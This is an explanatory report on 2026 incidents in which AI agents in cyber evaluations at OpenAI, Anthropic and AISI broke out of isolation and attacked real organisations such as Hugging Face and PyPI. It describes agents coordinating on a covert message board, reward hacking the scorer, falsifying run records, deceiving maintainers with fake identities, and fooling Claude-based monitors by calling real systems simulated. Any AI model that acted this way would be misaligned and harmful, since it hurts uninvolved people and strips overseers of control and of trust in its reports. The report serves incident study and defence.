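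### The first way out

The incident began in training, before the ExploitGym runs. On 8 May an agent had to complete a spreadsheet using files on Google Drive. It could not open the files because its internet access was blocked, though OpenAI had not meant the task to be impossible. After working on it for a long time, the agent tried to reach the internet through the proxy. The attempt failed but left a file behind.

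On 12 May, another agent in training needed a protein database file it did not have. It reasoned that an agent elsewhere might have the file, and left a note on the proxy: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" The next day, other agents started to find notes like this and add their own. The notes grew into what OpenAI calls a message board. The agents needed no exploit to write to the proxy, because OpenAI had given them the login.

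Also on 13 May, an agent with permission to browse the web searched Hugging Face for the missing file and used an exposed login token. OpenAI has found no evidence connecting this activity to the July breach, but the agents took much the same approach in both cases.

By 26 May, agents had reached the internet through a flaw in the proxy, partly using information from the message board. Around the same time, an OpenAI team noticed an agent using the board and saw forbidden internet access. Agents kept using the board and the proxy for another month.

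On 26 June, agents in an ExploitGym run used a different flaw to gain administrator access to the proxy. The next day, a monitoring tool flagged scanning inside the research network. Responders traced the scanning to ExploitGym and found that agents were using the proxy as a message board and as a route to other systems. The on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop.

An alert like this is easy to dismiss because a test of hacking skill is supposed to produce activity that looks like hacking. But the responders had also learned that agents meant to be isolated were exchanging messages, which was not part of the test.

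Late on 4 July, the agents' traffic overloaded the proxy and crashed it. Responders investigating the crash on 5 July found an unauthorised user account and changes that only an administrator could have made. They took the proxy offline and revoked the agents' credentials. As with the Morris worm, an unintended overload exposed the intrusion.

### The repair that lasted two days

OpenAI rebuilt the proxy, removed the shared login from new work and blocked the routes it knew about. It reported the flaw to JFrog, which makes the proxy software. The leaders responsible for incident response had not yet understood what the message board meant. Cyber evaluations resumed on 7 July.

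The rebuilt proxy came online at 1:16 a.m. UTC on 6 July. An agent reached a public bug tracker on the internet just under 47 hours later, at 12:06 a.m. on 8 July. OpenAI had paused its cyber evaluations for much of that time.

Agents also set up new message boards on 8 July. Rebuilding the proxy had erased the old messages, but it could not remove what the research model had learned from using the proxy. OpenAI had trained the model during the weeks when the first board and the route to the internet were available.

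On 9 July an agent broke out of its container into the virtual machine around it and tried to connect to the internet directly. OpenAI's network controls blocked the connection, so the agent got around them by going through the proxy.

Agents also took over a test application that a customer of the cloud company Modal had put online without requiring a login. They used it for easier internet access and later to launch parts of the attack on Hugging Face. The agents did not compromise Modal's own platform, but the customer's system was among the first outside systems they entered.

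### Inside Hugging Face

On 10 July an agent found 14 working Hugging Face login tokens exposed in a public dataset and posted them on the message board. Early the next morning, an agent exploited a flaw in how Hugging Face processed uploaded datasets. One of the company's servers returned credentials for its production systems, which serve its users.

At 4:07 p.m. UTC on 11 July, agents ran their first command on a Hugging Face server. They began with access to a single worker, a program that processes datasets, and in less than 13 hours had administrator-level access to several groups of machines. By the end they had run code on 41 workers, downloaded four private code repositories, and copied credentials for the company's private network, cloud accounts and messaging system. One agent altered a private repository and proposed a change to the company's code, but the change never reached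 the live service.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports no evidence of tampering with public models or datasets. However, the agents copied private data and placed some of it in public repositories.

Hugging Face later counted about 17,600 actions by the agents. skybrian, in *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*, quotes the company's estimate that the agents spent roughly two and a half days inside its infrastructure. But the actions in its count stretch over nearly four and a half days, from 9 to 13 July, because they include preparations elsewhere. Using the daily figures in noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, we can add up the three days of the breach:

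7,677 + 3,892 + 1,130 = 12,699 actions

On 11 July, the agents averaged more than five actions a minute. This is a minimum, because Hugging Face could count only the actions it recovered from logs.

At about 1:30 a.m. on 12 July, a large share of the agents, including the most important coordinators of the attack, stopped at the same time. Investigators think an outside process ended their runs but do not know why. Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on 13 July, before OpenAI had noticed the breach.

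### How the two companies made the connection

Hugging Face detected the intrusion with a monitoring system that uses an AI model to sort security alerts. Its staff first tried to reconstruct what had happened by giving the attack logs to leading commercial models, but the models' safeguards blocked the work because the logs contained real attack commands. Those safeguards had been off for the attacking agents. Hugging Face then switched to GLM-5.2, a model it could run on its own machines.

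Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July and attributed it to an autonomous agent system, but did not know which model was behind it. Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) called it one of the first documented cases of an AI agent driving a cyberattack. On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data.

OpenAI discovered its role in the breach because of a further attack. On 19 July, agents running on another internal model recovered keys that earlier agents had left on the proxy and used them to regain administrator access. A monitoring tool flagged unusual activity at 12:03 p.m., and responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 5:37 p.m. In the roughly five and a half hours between, agents took control of a machine in OpenAI's research infrastructure and read 956 stored secrets, such as access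 keys.

On 20 July responders found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored on an outside service. The responders called Hugging Face, which had already replaced two of those credentials after its own breach. Hugging Face's investigators had also found the address of OpenAI's proxy in their records. OpenAI announced the connection on 21 July, about eight weeks after one of its teams first saw the forbidden internet access. It has since rebuilt its isolation and expanded its monitoring and shutdown tools.

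### Communication between isolated agents

OpenAI invited three outside researchers to study what the agents had done. Two came from METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had used the main message board, posting more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. About 700 of these agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face.

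The main board began at about 11 p.m. on 8 July with a request for help from an agent that had concluded its task was impossible. Within three hours, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. The next morning an agent with the same task and a much larger budget took over the first agent's notes. It became a coordinator and sent about a tenth of all the assignments on the board while it was active.

Some agents gave up their own chances to help the others. An agent normally stops when it submits its answer, so it can't learn how the scorer treats that answer. Coordinators recruited agents with little budget left, asking them to try risky experiments and send back what they learned. When others urged an agent that still had a very large budget to end its run for such a test, it concluded "Sacrifice rational" in its chain of thought.

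The agents also developed rules for working together, such as asking for objections before a risky step. One agent considered emailing a real researcher to request access to a dataset, but dropped the idea after another agent vetoed it as social engineering (manipulating people to get access). But this restraint was unreliable. In another case, an agent waited only about 40 seconds for objections and went ahead when none arrived.

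OpenAI's instructions told the agents to use only the assigned flaw. In the samples that Wijk and colleagues checked, agents often recognised that attacking Hugging Face was outside the task. One acknowledged this and then wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." At least one refused to take part. But of 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack, more than 90% took part.

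None of the agents alerted a human, and a search of about 1,300 transcripts found only three to six cases in which an agent considered it. Nearly all of the agents ran on the same model and probably shared the same blind spot, which would explain why none of them alerted anyone even though there were so many.

### Why they attacked Hugging Face

Hugging Face concluded that the agents were trying to steal solutions to the benchmark. OpenAI also describes the incident as an attempt to cheat by finding the solutions online. Wijk and colleagues think the agents were more focused on how the scorer worked. They had AI analysts classify 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. About 60% were mainly trying to understand the scorer, and about 30% were mainly trying to get solutions or records of other agents' attempts.

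The researchers did not check these classifications closely, and the two motives overlapped in most agents. But the researchers' explanation fits better with what else the agents knew. Many were confident that their tasks were impossible, so they had little reason to search for solutions. Within hours of setting up the main board, they had also worked out how to calculate the correct flag for any task.

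The agents had read the ExploitGym paper, which describes a second stage of scoring that would reject a flag obtained in the wrong way, so they did not simply submit the flags they had calculated. Hundreds of them broke into another company's systems, largely to find a way past this second stage. OpenAI was not using it, so the calculated flags would have passed.

### The limits of a six-day investigation

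The outside researchers spent six days at OpenAI over three visits between 29 July and 16 August. They took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000. OpenAI set the dates they could investigate, supplied the data and could remove non-public information from what they published. Almost all the transcripts dated from 7 July or later. The researchers were not asked to examine how the behaviour arose in training, the later attack on OpenAI's systems or the company's response.

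OpenAI first gave the researchers about 285 transcripts, which included the source of only about a quarter of the messages about the attack. On the third visit, OpenAI provided many more, bringing the total to about 1,300. The researchers then picked 100 messages at random and found the exact action that had produced 93 of them. This is good evidence that they had most of the relevant records by the end.

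Many of those transcripts ran to millions of words or word fragments, so the researchers relied on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the attack, to read them. These analyst agents made mistakes that went unnoticed for some time, and they often adopted the viewpoint of the agents they were studying. The attacking agents had also tried to alter the records of their runs. About 7% of the transcripts contained false entries, although the ones the researchers found were small tests.

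The count of 1,200 agents is more reliable than the count of 700 attackers. The first comes from a simple text search for agents that used the board, while the second depends on the AI analysts' judgement of what each agent was doing. Conclusions about motives are even less certain.

### The effect of impossible tasks

Not every flaw that crashes a program lets an attacker control it. Wang and colleagues warned that some tasks might be impossible, and they did not have a working exploit for every task.

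OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, or 22%. Yet 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board came from this group. To see how large the difference is, suppose that the agents discussed 100 tasks. Of those, 93 would come from the 198 unsolved tasks and 7 from the 700 that some model had solved:

93 ÷ 198 ≈ 0.47

7 ÷ 700 = 0.01

0.47 ÷ 0.01 = 47

An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to appear on the board as a solved one. The ratio does not depend on how many tasks the agents discussed in total.

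Failed attempts at a task probably explain much of this difference, but time may explain some of it. An agent that solves its task can submit and stop, while one that cannot solve it keeps working and has more time to come across the board.

The unsolved tasks also differ somewhat from the impossible ones. Wijk and colleagues cite an estimate by the ExploitGym team that 30 to 40% of the tasks are impossible with the assigned flaw. That would be about 270 to 360 tasks, more than the 198 that remained unsolved. This is probably because OpenAI did not check which flaw an agent had used, so an agent could solve an "impossible" task through a different flaw.

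In the tests by Wang and colleagues, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, an earlier model, often decided that a flaw was unusable and stopped early. It spent an average of 14 minutes per task and solved only seven tasks. OpenAI's agents rarely gave up, which makes them better at hard tasks but also more likely to keep going when only forbidden options remain.

### Longer reasoning and rewarded shortcuts

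OpenAI gave its agents different limits on how much they could reason, some far above those in its public products. Agents with higher limits were generally more likely to join the message board. This is a problem for anyone measuring a model's full ability, because the long runs used to do so also give the model more time to go outside the task's scope.

OpenAI then looked back through training and found that it had rewarded similar behaviour. In one exercise, an agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. It exploited a flaw in the setup, copied the hidden original and received a reward. In another, an agent had to make a social media post show a particular time, but the site offered no way to set it. The agent took control of the machine, used that control to change the time and also received a reward.

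These rewards depended on the result, regardless of how the agent had achieved it. During part of one training run that contributed to the research model, the agents increasingly probed systems outside their tasks. The overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed fairly level, but serious cases, such as sharing data with other agents, rose sharply. OpenAI believes this grew out of training with an official collaboration tool, where working with other agents was useful.

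It is hard to train this behaviour away without making the agent less resourceful, because good programmers also look for shortcuts and try another tool when the first one fails. Whether an action is resourceful or a break-in often depends on who owns the system and what they have allowed, and rewarding an agent for right answers does not teach it to tell the difference.

After the incident, OpenAI reran ExploitGym with the system prompt and agent software from its public products. In preliminary experiments, these instructions could reduce the agents' tendency to compromise outside infrastructure more than a hundredfold, but that would not be enough on its own at this scale. If the same reduction applied to the 700 attackers, about seven would remain, and a single attacker found the flaw that first exposed Hugging Face's credentials.

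### Ordinary error or new capability?

There is a strong case that this was an ordinary infrastructure failure. OpenAI gave untrusted agents a shared login to an internet-connected service. Staff saw the agents misusing that service and let the run continue. On 19 July agents took control of a machine through a publicly known Linux flaw, so OpenAI had failed to install an available fix or otherwise protect it. Hugging Face also had familiar weaknesses, including credentials that let an intruder move from one system to many others.

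SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* describes the attack as new in its speed and autonomy but not in its methods. It recommends long-established defences, such as isolating whatever runs code and replacing credentials often.

One argument that the agents showed a new capability is that some of the flaws in the proxy were zero-days, which OpenAI could not have fixed by installing updates. Willison's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026) calls the attack very sophisticated and notes that JFrog's release notes credit OpenAI with finding eight separate flaws. The agents also broke into production systems that Hugging Face was actively monitoring. They did this by sharing discoveries among hundreds of runs, which few human attackers could match.

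OpenAI's account supports both readings. The company describes the incident as a critical shift in security, but writes that basic measures such as isolation and limited access remain vital. It has some reason to emphasise the agents' capability, because failing to stop an unprecedented attacker sounds better than failing to act on an alert. Yet it says its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. If so, staff could have caught even this attack with a system that monitored the agents' reasoning and actions.

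Ordinary errors seem the better explanation for the breach. If staff had stopped the run on 27 June and inspected the proxy, they would probably have found the previous day's administrator access a week sooner. If they had loaded the necessary packages in advance and cut the proxy off from the internet, agents could not have used its zero-days to get out. That would have been inconvenient, but it would have required no new technology.

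The agents' capability better explains why the repair failed, because they invented a new route past it within two days. Finding a flaw, closing it and restarting is normal practice, and it might have been enough against a weaker model. The Morris worm also got past a partial repair, but it had only the routes Morris had given it and could not invent another once administrators had closed them all.

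## Claude's attacks on real systems in tests described as offline

After OpenAI announced that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, Anthropic searched its own cyber evaluations for similar incidents and found that Claude models had also attacked real organisations. The test environments were connected to the internet, so the models did not need to break out of a sandbox. Anthropic had told the models in its prompts that there was no connection.

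Anthropic reported three incidents on 30 July 2026 and a fourth in September. Together they involved four models and seven runs. In July the company mainly blamed the way the tests were set up, but by September it also blamed the models.

### An open connection nobody knew about

All four incidents happened in capture-the-flag exercises from Irregular, a company that tests AI models' hacking skills for several leading developers. Anthropic's prompts described each exercise as a simulation without internet access, but did not define the scope or limit where the model could look for the flag. A configuration error had left the internet connection open. Anthropic attributes the error to a misunderstanding between the two companies and says neither knew the connection was open until July.

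The only boundary the models knew about was therefore a false statement that didn't forbid anything. A model that believed the statement could conclude that every system it reached was part of the exercise and that any sign of the real internet was simulated. Anthropic now wants its partners to phrase boundaries as instructions (*Improving our alignment and security efforts*, 2026).

In mid-August, Irregular gave its own account in *Addressing Recent Incidents*, which confirms that internet access was "unintentionally made available" but doesn't explain how. Like AISI, Irregular argues that realistic tests sometimes need internet access, but that doesn't explain why the connection was open in a test the customer believed was offline.

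Most of Irregular's account concerns one incident, in which a fictional company had the same name as a real website. Irregular says the real site's security was so poor that most leading models could easily break in, and concludes that the incident shows nothing notable about any model's capabilities or behaviour. Poor security explains why the attack succeeded, but not why a model attacked a real company.

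Models from OpenAI and Meta also reached the internet during Irregular's tests, according to The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem*. Irregular described the cases as a single issue and did not say how many there were. Alan Woodward, a computer scientist quoted by The Record, objected that incidents with a shared cause are still separate incidents. He also noted that Irregular gave three explanations for why a name used in testing matched a real site's: its staff made a mistake, the real site was obscure, and new websites can appear after a test is written. Irregular proposes checking names again before each test, which would help mainly with new websites.

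### The company with a fictional target's name

Claude Opus 4.7 had to find the name of a particular user of a fictional company's chat application. The model had often given up within minutes in ExploitGym, but here it took about 1,800 actions attacking the permitted target without finding the name. It then searched for anything else that belonged to the fictional company and found a real company with almost the same name.

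The model noted in its chain of thought that the website was real, but attacked it anyway. In the run that Anthropic studied most closely, the model downloaded every user's email address, deleted an account and copied people's chat histories. It stopped only when the company's system no longer responded.

Three other runs attacked the same company. In all four runs, the model eventually recognised that the system was real, but it never stopped for that reason. The attacks also gave the model access to a database containing several hundred rows of production data. In July, Anthropic considered this the most serious impact of the three incidents it then knew about.

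### The malicious package

In its exercise, Claude Mythos 5 found login details that gave it internet access. It also found instructions telling the fictional company's employees to install a Python package that did not exist. Mythos decided to publish a malicious package under that name on PyPI, the public registry for Python software, and wait for the fictional company's computers to install it.

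Early in the run, Claude reasoned that doing this on the real internet would be an attack and "NOT okay". It then concluded that the environment was staged, because it didn't recognise the organisations that had issued the security certificates for its connections and because the date was 2026. The certificates were genuine and the date was correct.

Mythos took more than 1,300 further actions to publish the package. It needed an email address to register with PyPI, looked for a phone number to get the email address, and tried to find money to pay for the phone number. It eventually found a free email service that PyPI accepted.

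Fifteen outside systems installed the package. Anthropic believes all of them belonged to security companies that scan new packages for malicious code. One scanner exposed its company's credentials, and Mythos used them to enter that company's live database. The session timed out while Mythos was preparing another package.

Hakan (2026), in *Edition 14*, a journalist's newsletter, traced the package through public records and found that it was published on 18 July and that PyPI quarantined it within 18 minutes. Anthropic gives the time as less than an hour and credits PyPI's security systems with removing the package. The Austrian newspaper Heute, in *KI außer Kontrolle* (2026), credits a security expert in Vienna who raised the alarm. Both may have played a part. The harm also stayed small because security scanners installed the package first, though Mythos could not control who would install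 it.

### The model that stopped

An internal research model, about as capable as Mythos 5, was attacking its permitted target when the test environment shut the machine down, as it did automatically after 24 hours. While looking for the missing target, the model reached the internet. It ran many tests to find out whether this was the real internet and concluded that it was a sealed copy.

The model scanned about 9,000 targets. It treated machines with addresses near its original target as part of other contestants' exercises and as open to attack. Anthropic first wrote that the model had broken into several of these machines, but later corrected this to one. The model downloaded files from that machine and installed a script to control it remotely.

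In one run, the model recognised a real company's name more than 450 actions after it began attacking neighbouring systems. It then declared the company out of scope and stopped. No other run ended because the model realised its target was real.

### The run that could not quit

The earliest case, in January 2026, involved an unfinished version of Claude Opus 4.6. The model accidentally cut itself off from its target by giving it the same network address as another machine. It determined that the task was now impossible and tried to end it with a command, but a fault in Anthropic's test software made the command fail. The model tried to give up seven more times.

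In between, it kept looking for the flag. It reached the internet by the same route the research model later used and entered an outside organisation's machine. There it found a password that gave it administrator access, collected more credentials, changed settings and read one person's private information. The run ended when the model used up its token budget.

In at least three of the four incidents, the permitted route had failed before the model attacked outside systems. OpenAI's agents also turned to other systems when their tasks seemed impossible. Anthropic later replayed the research model's run with a new instruction that let it end a broken task without penalty. In every replay, the model quit within four turns of finding its target gone. Giving models a working way to quit takes very little effort and might have prevented two of these incidents.

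The seven runs each lasted between about 10 and 34 hours of active work, and no person intervened in any of them.

### Two searches for incidents

On 23 July, two days after OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic began its review and stopped all its cyber evaluations. It found the first three incidents on 24 July and notified Irregular and the affected organisations on 27 July. The two organisations it could reach had not noticed the attacks.

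The first search covered 141,006 runs in which Anthropic thought Claude could have had internet access. To disclose any incidents quickly, the company relied on an AI agent to find the relevant transcripts, and the agent missed a set from runs that also had access. Staff found the missing set in August while collecting records for METR, and it contained the January case. Reading the first set of transcripts more carefully would not have uncovered that case. This kind of search works only if Anthropic knows which tests could have had internet access, and it had already been wrong about that once.

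The second search made fewer assumptions and covered roughly 481 million transcripts, including many unrelated to hacking. A first scan looked for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million transcripts, or about 2%. Claude then reviewed those and found the same four incidents, but no others that were as serious.

This is reassuring, since the search could evidently recognise such cases. But Claude was reviewing Claude's reasoning, which can mislead it. One of Anthropic's monitoring systems, also based on Claude, flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because Mythos's talk of a simulation led it to classify them as harmless. The second search could have missed another case for the same reason.

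Irregular says such incidents occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 of its advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of turns. Anthropic's first search found six harmful runs:

141,006 ÷ 6 = 23,501

That is about one run in 23,500, which is consistent with Irregular's figure. A reviewer reading a few hundred transcripts would probably have seen nothing wrong. But Irregular runs at least thousands of simulations before a model's release, usually in two or three days, so even behaviour this rare will eventually appear.

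### Anthropic's change of mind

In July, Anthropic judged the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, in which a model itself behaves badly. The models had received false information and, "arguably reasonably", mistook real systems for simulated ones. The company was encouraged that the research model, the newest of the three, had stopped on its own, but cautioned that three incidents were not a controlled comparison.

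By 31 August, Anthropic suspected two faults in the models as well. In a fuller assessment in September, it called them biased reasoning and recklessness. Biased reasoning means interpreting evidence in whatever way justifies what the model is already doing. Recklessness means being willing to keep pursuing a task even when this could cause harm.

Anthropic admits that it should not have made such strong claims in July about what Claude believed based only on what Claude said. A chain of thought is useful evidence of how a model reasons, but a conclusion written there can have little influence on what the model does next.

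Anthropic still thinks proper isolation from the internet would have prevented all four incidents, but the September assessment adds that the models behaved badly once isolation had failed.

### Replaying the runs

Much of the support for the new view comes from resampling. Researchers cut a transcript at a chosen point, sometimes edit what the model has just seen, and let the model continue from there many times. If changing the evidence in the transcript changes the model's actions, that evidence probably mattered to its decision.

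The researchers first checked whether Mythos 5 could recognise the real internet. They took the results of its commands out of the transcript and showed them one at a time to fresh copies of the model, which judged that 79% came from real systems. During the incident, Mythos had clearly described the evidence as real in only three cases, about 1% of its actions. It could evidently recognise real systems, but it interpreted the evidence differently in the middle of its task.

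The researchers then replayed the run from the point where Mythos was about to commit to publishing the package. When they added evidence that the systems were real, Mythos acknowledged this possibility in about 88% of replays, up from about 11%. But it still went ahead in about 45% of replays, the same as before. In one replay it wrote "proceeding regardless" after describing the registry as either real or a very complete simulation.

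Only an explicit statement that the system was on the public internet and not a replica had a clear effect. When the researchers added a line saying this, Mythos never uploaded the package by its original route, but in 22% of replays it looked for a simulated registry to use instead.

A reminder of the scope also worked, but its effect faded quickly. Mythos stopped immediately in 90% of replays when the reminder was the last thing it had read, but in only 40% when it had taken three turns since. Anthropic calls this a momentum effect and saw it in the other two incidents it studied closely. In runs of more than a thousand actions, even an accurate reminder seems to be weak protection if it is a single sentence at the start of the prompt.

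The research model's decision to stop also turned out to be less encouraging than it had seemed. When the researchers replayed up to ten actions from the moment it recognised the real company, it backed off in only 5.5% of replays. It might still have stopped later. If each stretch of ten actions had the same independent 5.5% chance of ending the attack, the chance that it would stop within 13 stretches would be:

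1 − 0.945¹³ ≈ 0.52

The model would then have had about an even chance of stopping within 130 actions. But a model that has just justified an attack may be more likely to justify the next step too, so its chances of stopping at each action may not be independent. Anthropic doesn't know whether they are.

Opus 4.7 already thought the company was real, so adding a record that it had existed for years made no difference. But when the researchers inserted a notice that access was not permitted, the share of replays in which the model interacted with the company's systems fell from about 69% to 23%, and in most of those it only read data. A stronger note from the operator reduced the share to zero.

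The researchers could not reproduce the original environments exactly in these experiments, and most replays started with a long history of the model's earlier actions, which may have encouraged it to continue. Other AI models graded most of the answers. Comparisons between edited and unedited versions are more trustworthy than any single percentage, because a grader's errors should affect both versions similarly.

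Anthropic also used tools meant to translate a model's internal activity into words. These tools sometimes detected signs that Mythos thought a system was real while it wrote that the system was simulated. The tools can invent explanations, and Anthropic treats their results as weak evidence, though the case against Mythos doesn't depend on them.

Almost all of this analysis is Anthropic's own, although the company published the transcript of the Mythos run. It also signed an agreement with METR for an independent investigation of all four incidents, initially for eight weeks, with access to staff and additional transcripts. METR had not published its findings by early December 2026, but it had published two other reviews concerning Anthropic. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, relied only on the company's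 risk report. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) covers a different subject, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Similar redactions would make the incident review much less useful to outsiders.

### Does believing in a simulation excuse an attack?

A pilot who crashes a flight simulator hasn't hurt anyone, and if Claude sincerely thought it was attacking a simulation, perhaps only the people who misinformed it were at fault. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* takes roughly this view, describing a model that simply believed an accidental lie.

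This has some merit. Cyber exercises contain realistic details on purpose, so a website can look real and still be part of the exercise. Anthropic's prompts also gave the models a ready explanation for anything that looked out of place.

But the excuse applies to only two of the seven runs. In its four runs, Opus 4.7 recognised that the company was real but assumed it had agreed to take part, and hardly ever questioned this. When the researchers asked who had given permission, Opus 4.7 admitted every time that it had no permission. The early Opus 4.6 never described its surroundings as simulated either. It treated the machines as part of the exercise and only briefly considered that they might belong to someone else.

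The excuse is most plausible for the research model, which tested whether the internet was real and whose belief affected its behaviour. When the researchers wrote into its reasoning that the systems were real, it always backed off, and when they wrote that the internet was simulated, it never did. Its conclusion was still biased. A fresh copy of the model thought that 66% of the evidence pointed to the real internet, but during the run the model had read only 31% that way. When asked follow-up questions, it admitted at least some bias every time.

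Mythos 5 has a much weaker claim. It never tested its surroundings systematically, and new evidence changed what it wrote far more than what it did. In one follow-up interview, it put the chance that its target was real at 5%. The researchers asked why it was going ahead when it had said it would not take this step against a real target. Mythos then lowered its estimate to 1–2%, although it had learned nothing new about the target.

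Even an honest estimate of a 5% chance that the target was real would not have justified the attack. If an agent attacks whenever it is 95% sure that a target is simulated, and its estimates are accurate, one attack in twenty will hit a real one. Such an attack harms people who never agreed to take part, whereas the evaluator loses only one run if the agent stops unnecessarily. An agent therefore has more reason to stop and ask when it is less certain.

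Mythos 5 also attacked outsiders in a British test whose evaluators had deliberately given it internet access. *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* (Arghire, 2026) reports that Anthropic later judged its behaviour there severe. The British test makes it harder to blame the July incident entirely on a mistaken claim about the network.

### The simulated replication

Seven runs are too few to measure how often a model behaves this way, so Anthropic built an artificial version of the exercise in which an AI auditor simulates the outside world. The task has no solution within its scope, but the model can reach what looks like the real internet. Anthropic counted how often a model took at least one severely harmful action, such as planting malicious code, faking an identity or breaking into an outsider's system.

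Over 150 runs, Mythos 5 did so in 82%. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so in 31% and 33%, which Anthropic presents as an improvement. Both clearly did better than Mythos 5, but four earlier models had lower rates than either: Sonnet 5 (12%), Opus 4.6 (21%), Opus 4.7 (22%) and Sonnet 4.6 (27%). The results therefore suggest that Mythos 5 was unusually bad, more than that the models are steadily improving.

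The percentages probably overstate how often the models would do this in a fixed environment, because the auditor tries to provoke bad behaviour. Nobody knows how often an ordinary user's task combines an impossible goal with unclear limits.

A deeper problem is that the test can't easily distinguish a cautious model from one that looks for excuses. A cautious model might notice that the auditor's messages read as if an AI wrote them and reasonably conclude that nobody could get hurt. In every run where a model caused severe harm, it had expressed the belief that something about the situation was fake, and it was right. In about three quarters of Mythos 5's harmful runs, it treated the whole environment as simulated. In the rest, it thought the infrastructure was real but took the people it met for bots or actors.

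The results still matter, because the July incidents show that models can also mistake the real internet for a simulation. A model that behaves well only when it thinks its surroundings are real can do real harm when it makes that mistake.

Anthropic ran two related tests. In one, models received ordinary programming and data tasks that they could not complete without probing or crossing a sandbox boundary. Mythos 5 attempted to cross it in 59% of runs, Opus 5 in 15% and Mythos 5.1 in none. The older Sonnet 4.6 attempted it in 70%. The behaviour therefore also occurs outside hacking exercises and in models other than Mythos 5.

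The other test was a simplified version of OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face. No model Anthropic had released carried out the attack, but a version of Opus 4.8 that researchers had deliberately trained to cheat for rewards carried it out in 38% of runs. This supports OpenAI's finding that rewarding shortcuts in training can lead to break-ins later.

### Where the bias came from

Anthropic did not find a single cause. Much of its models' training takes place in simulated environments, which may teach them to assume they are in a simulation whenever they are unsure. In one training task, Mythos 5 had no credit card, so it used a colleague's and justified this by reasoning, correctly, that it was in a sandbox. It justified reckless or dishonest behaviour this way in about 0.025% of its training episodes. The rate fell during training, so the training doesn't seem to have rewarded the habit consistently.

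A decision about the model's training probably made matters worse. Anthropic had prepared exercises in which the task was impossible and the model earned a reward only for accepting failure. It trained one version of Mythos 5 with a few of these exercises and another without them. Weak evidence suggested that the exercises made the model lazier, and employees found the version trained without them much more usable. That version did slightly worse in alignment tests, but the difference was within the usual variation between training runs, so Anthropic chose it.

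The company now says it was probably wrong to leave the exercises out. In a later experiment, it gave a wider range of them to a copy of Mythos 5 from partway through training. This reduced the biased reasoning but did not eliminate it. On a ten-point scale where lower is better, the copy averaged about 2.8, compared with 4.1 for the finished Mythos 5.

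## Tests with deliberate internet access

In July 2026 AISI deliberately gave agents live internet access during a cyber evaluation, and some of them used it to attack and deceive strangers. Anthropic also gave Claude live access in some of its evaluations. In October it reported that Claude had misused real websites, including one that collects tips about unsolved murders in Philadelphia.

### Two ranges and 122 runs

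AISI compared a new cyber range with one it already used by testing seven models in 122 runs across the two. It gave the agents open internet access and switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, as it normally did in its cyber tests.

In 10 of the runs, agents went beyond the scope of the exercise and targeted real people or organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions between 25 and 28 July. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. Sol's actions both came from one run, while Mythos 5's came from nine, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). AISI ran Mythos 5 43 times and Sol 35 times:

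9 ÷ 43 ≈ 21% of runs for Mythos 5

1 ÷ 35 ≈ 3% of runs for GPT-5.6 Sol

Mythos 5's rate is far higher than the one run in 23,500 that Anthropic found in its first search of its own tests, but the two figures aren't really comparable because Anthropic's total covers several models and probably many easier tasks. The nine British runs also weren't independent, since some agents found and used what an earlier one had left behind.

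None of the other five models did anything like this, but they had only 44 runs between them, or about nine each if AISI divided them evenly. A model that attacks outsiders in one run out of five on average would still have about a 13% chance of attacking no one in nine runs (0.8⁹ ≈ 0.13), so the absence of attacks is weak evidence that these models are safer.

### The attack on an open-source project

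In the most serious run, Mythos 5 attempted a supply-chain attack, putting malicious code into software that the victim will install. It submitted the code to a real open-source project on GitHub, researched the project's maintainers, and used several fake identities it had created to press one of them to approve the change. When someone publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier posts to look harmless and considered starting again under a new name.

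The maintainer refused the code. A member of the public suspected it was malicious and opened it in an isolated environment, where it could do no damage.

According to Risky Bulletin's *Meta's AI joins Anthropic and OpenAI in the hacky-hacky*, which summarizes AISI's technical report, Mythos 5 also sent malicious files directly to two people and hid instructions where other people's AI coding assistants might read and follow them. The technical report also records points at which the model held back from more extensive hacking.

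One agent left public messages on GitHub offering to work with other agents on the same challenge. It explained how to reuse the accounts and files it had created, and later agents found and used them. According to Risky Bulletin, this is probably what GPT-5.6 Sol came across. OpenAI's agents had needed a shared package server to exchange messages, but any agent with internet access can use a public website. Deleting a sandbox after each run doesn't remove what the agent has posted elsewhere. Reusing another agent's accounts also spoils the measurement, because the runs are no longer separate attempts.

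In September, Anthropic had pointed out that in its own four incidents Claude never tried to coordinate with other agents or conceal evidence. In the British test, Mythos 5 did both.

AISI noticed the activity on the morning of 28 July, when its security monitoring flagged data leaving through Tor, a network that disguises where internet traffic comes from. The agent was using Tor to get around some of GitHub's restrictions. The Tor traffic looked odd because the agents already had ordinary internet access. If Mythos 5 had used only ordinary web traffic, its activity would have been harder to notice, since AISI expected its agents to be online. Staff stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert.

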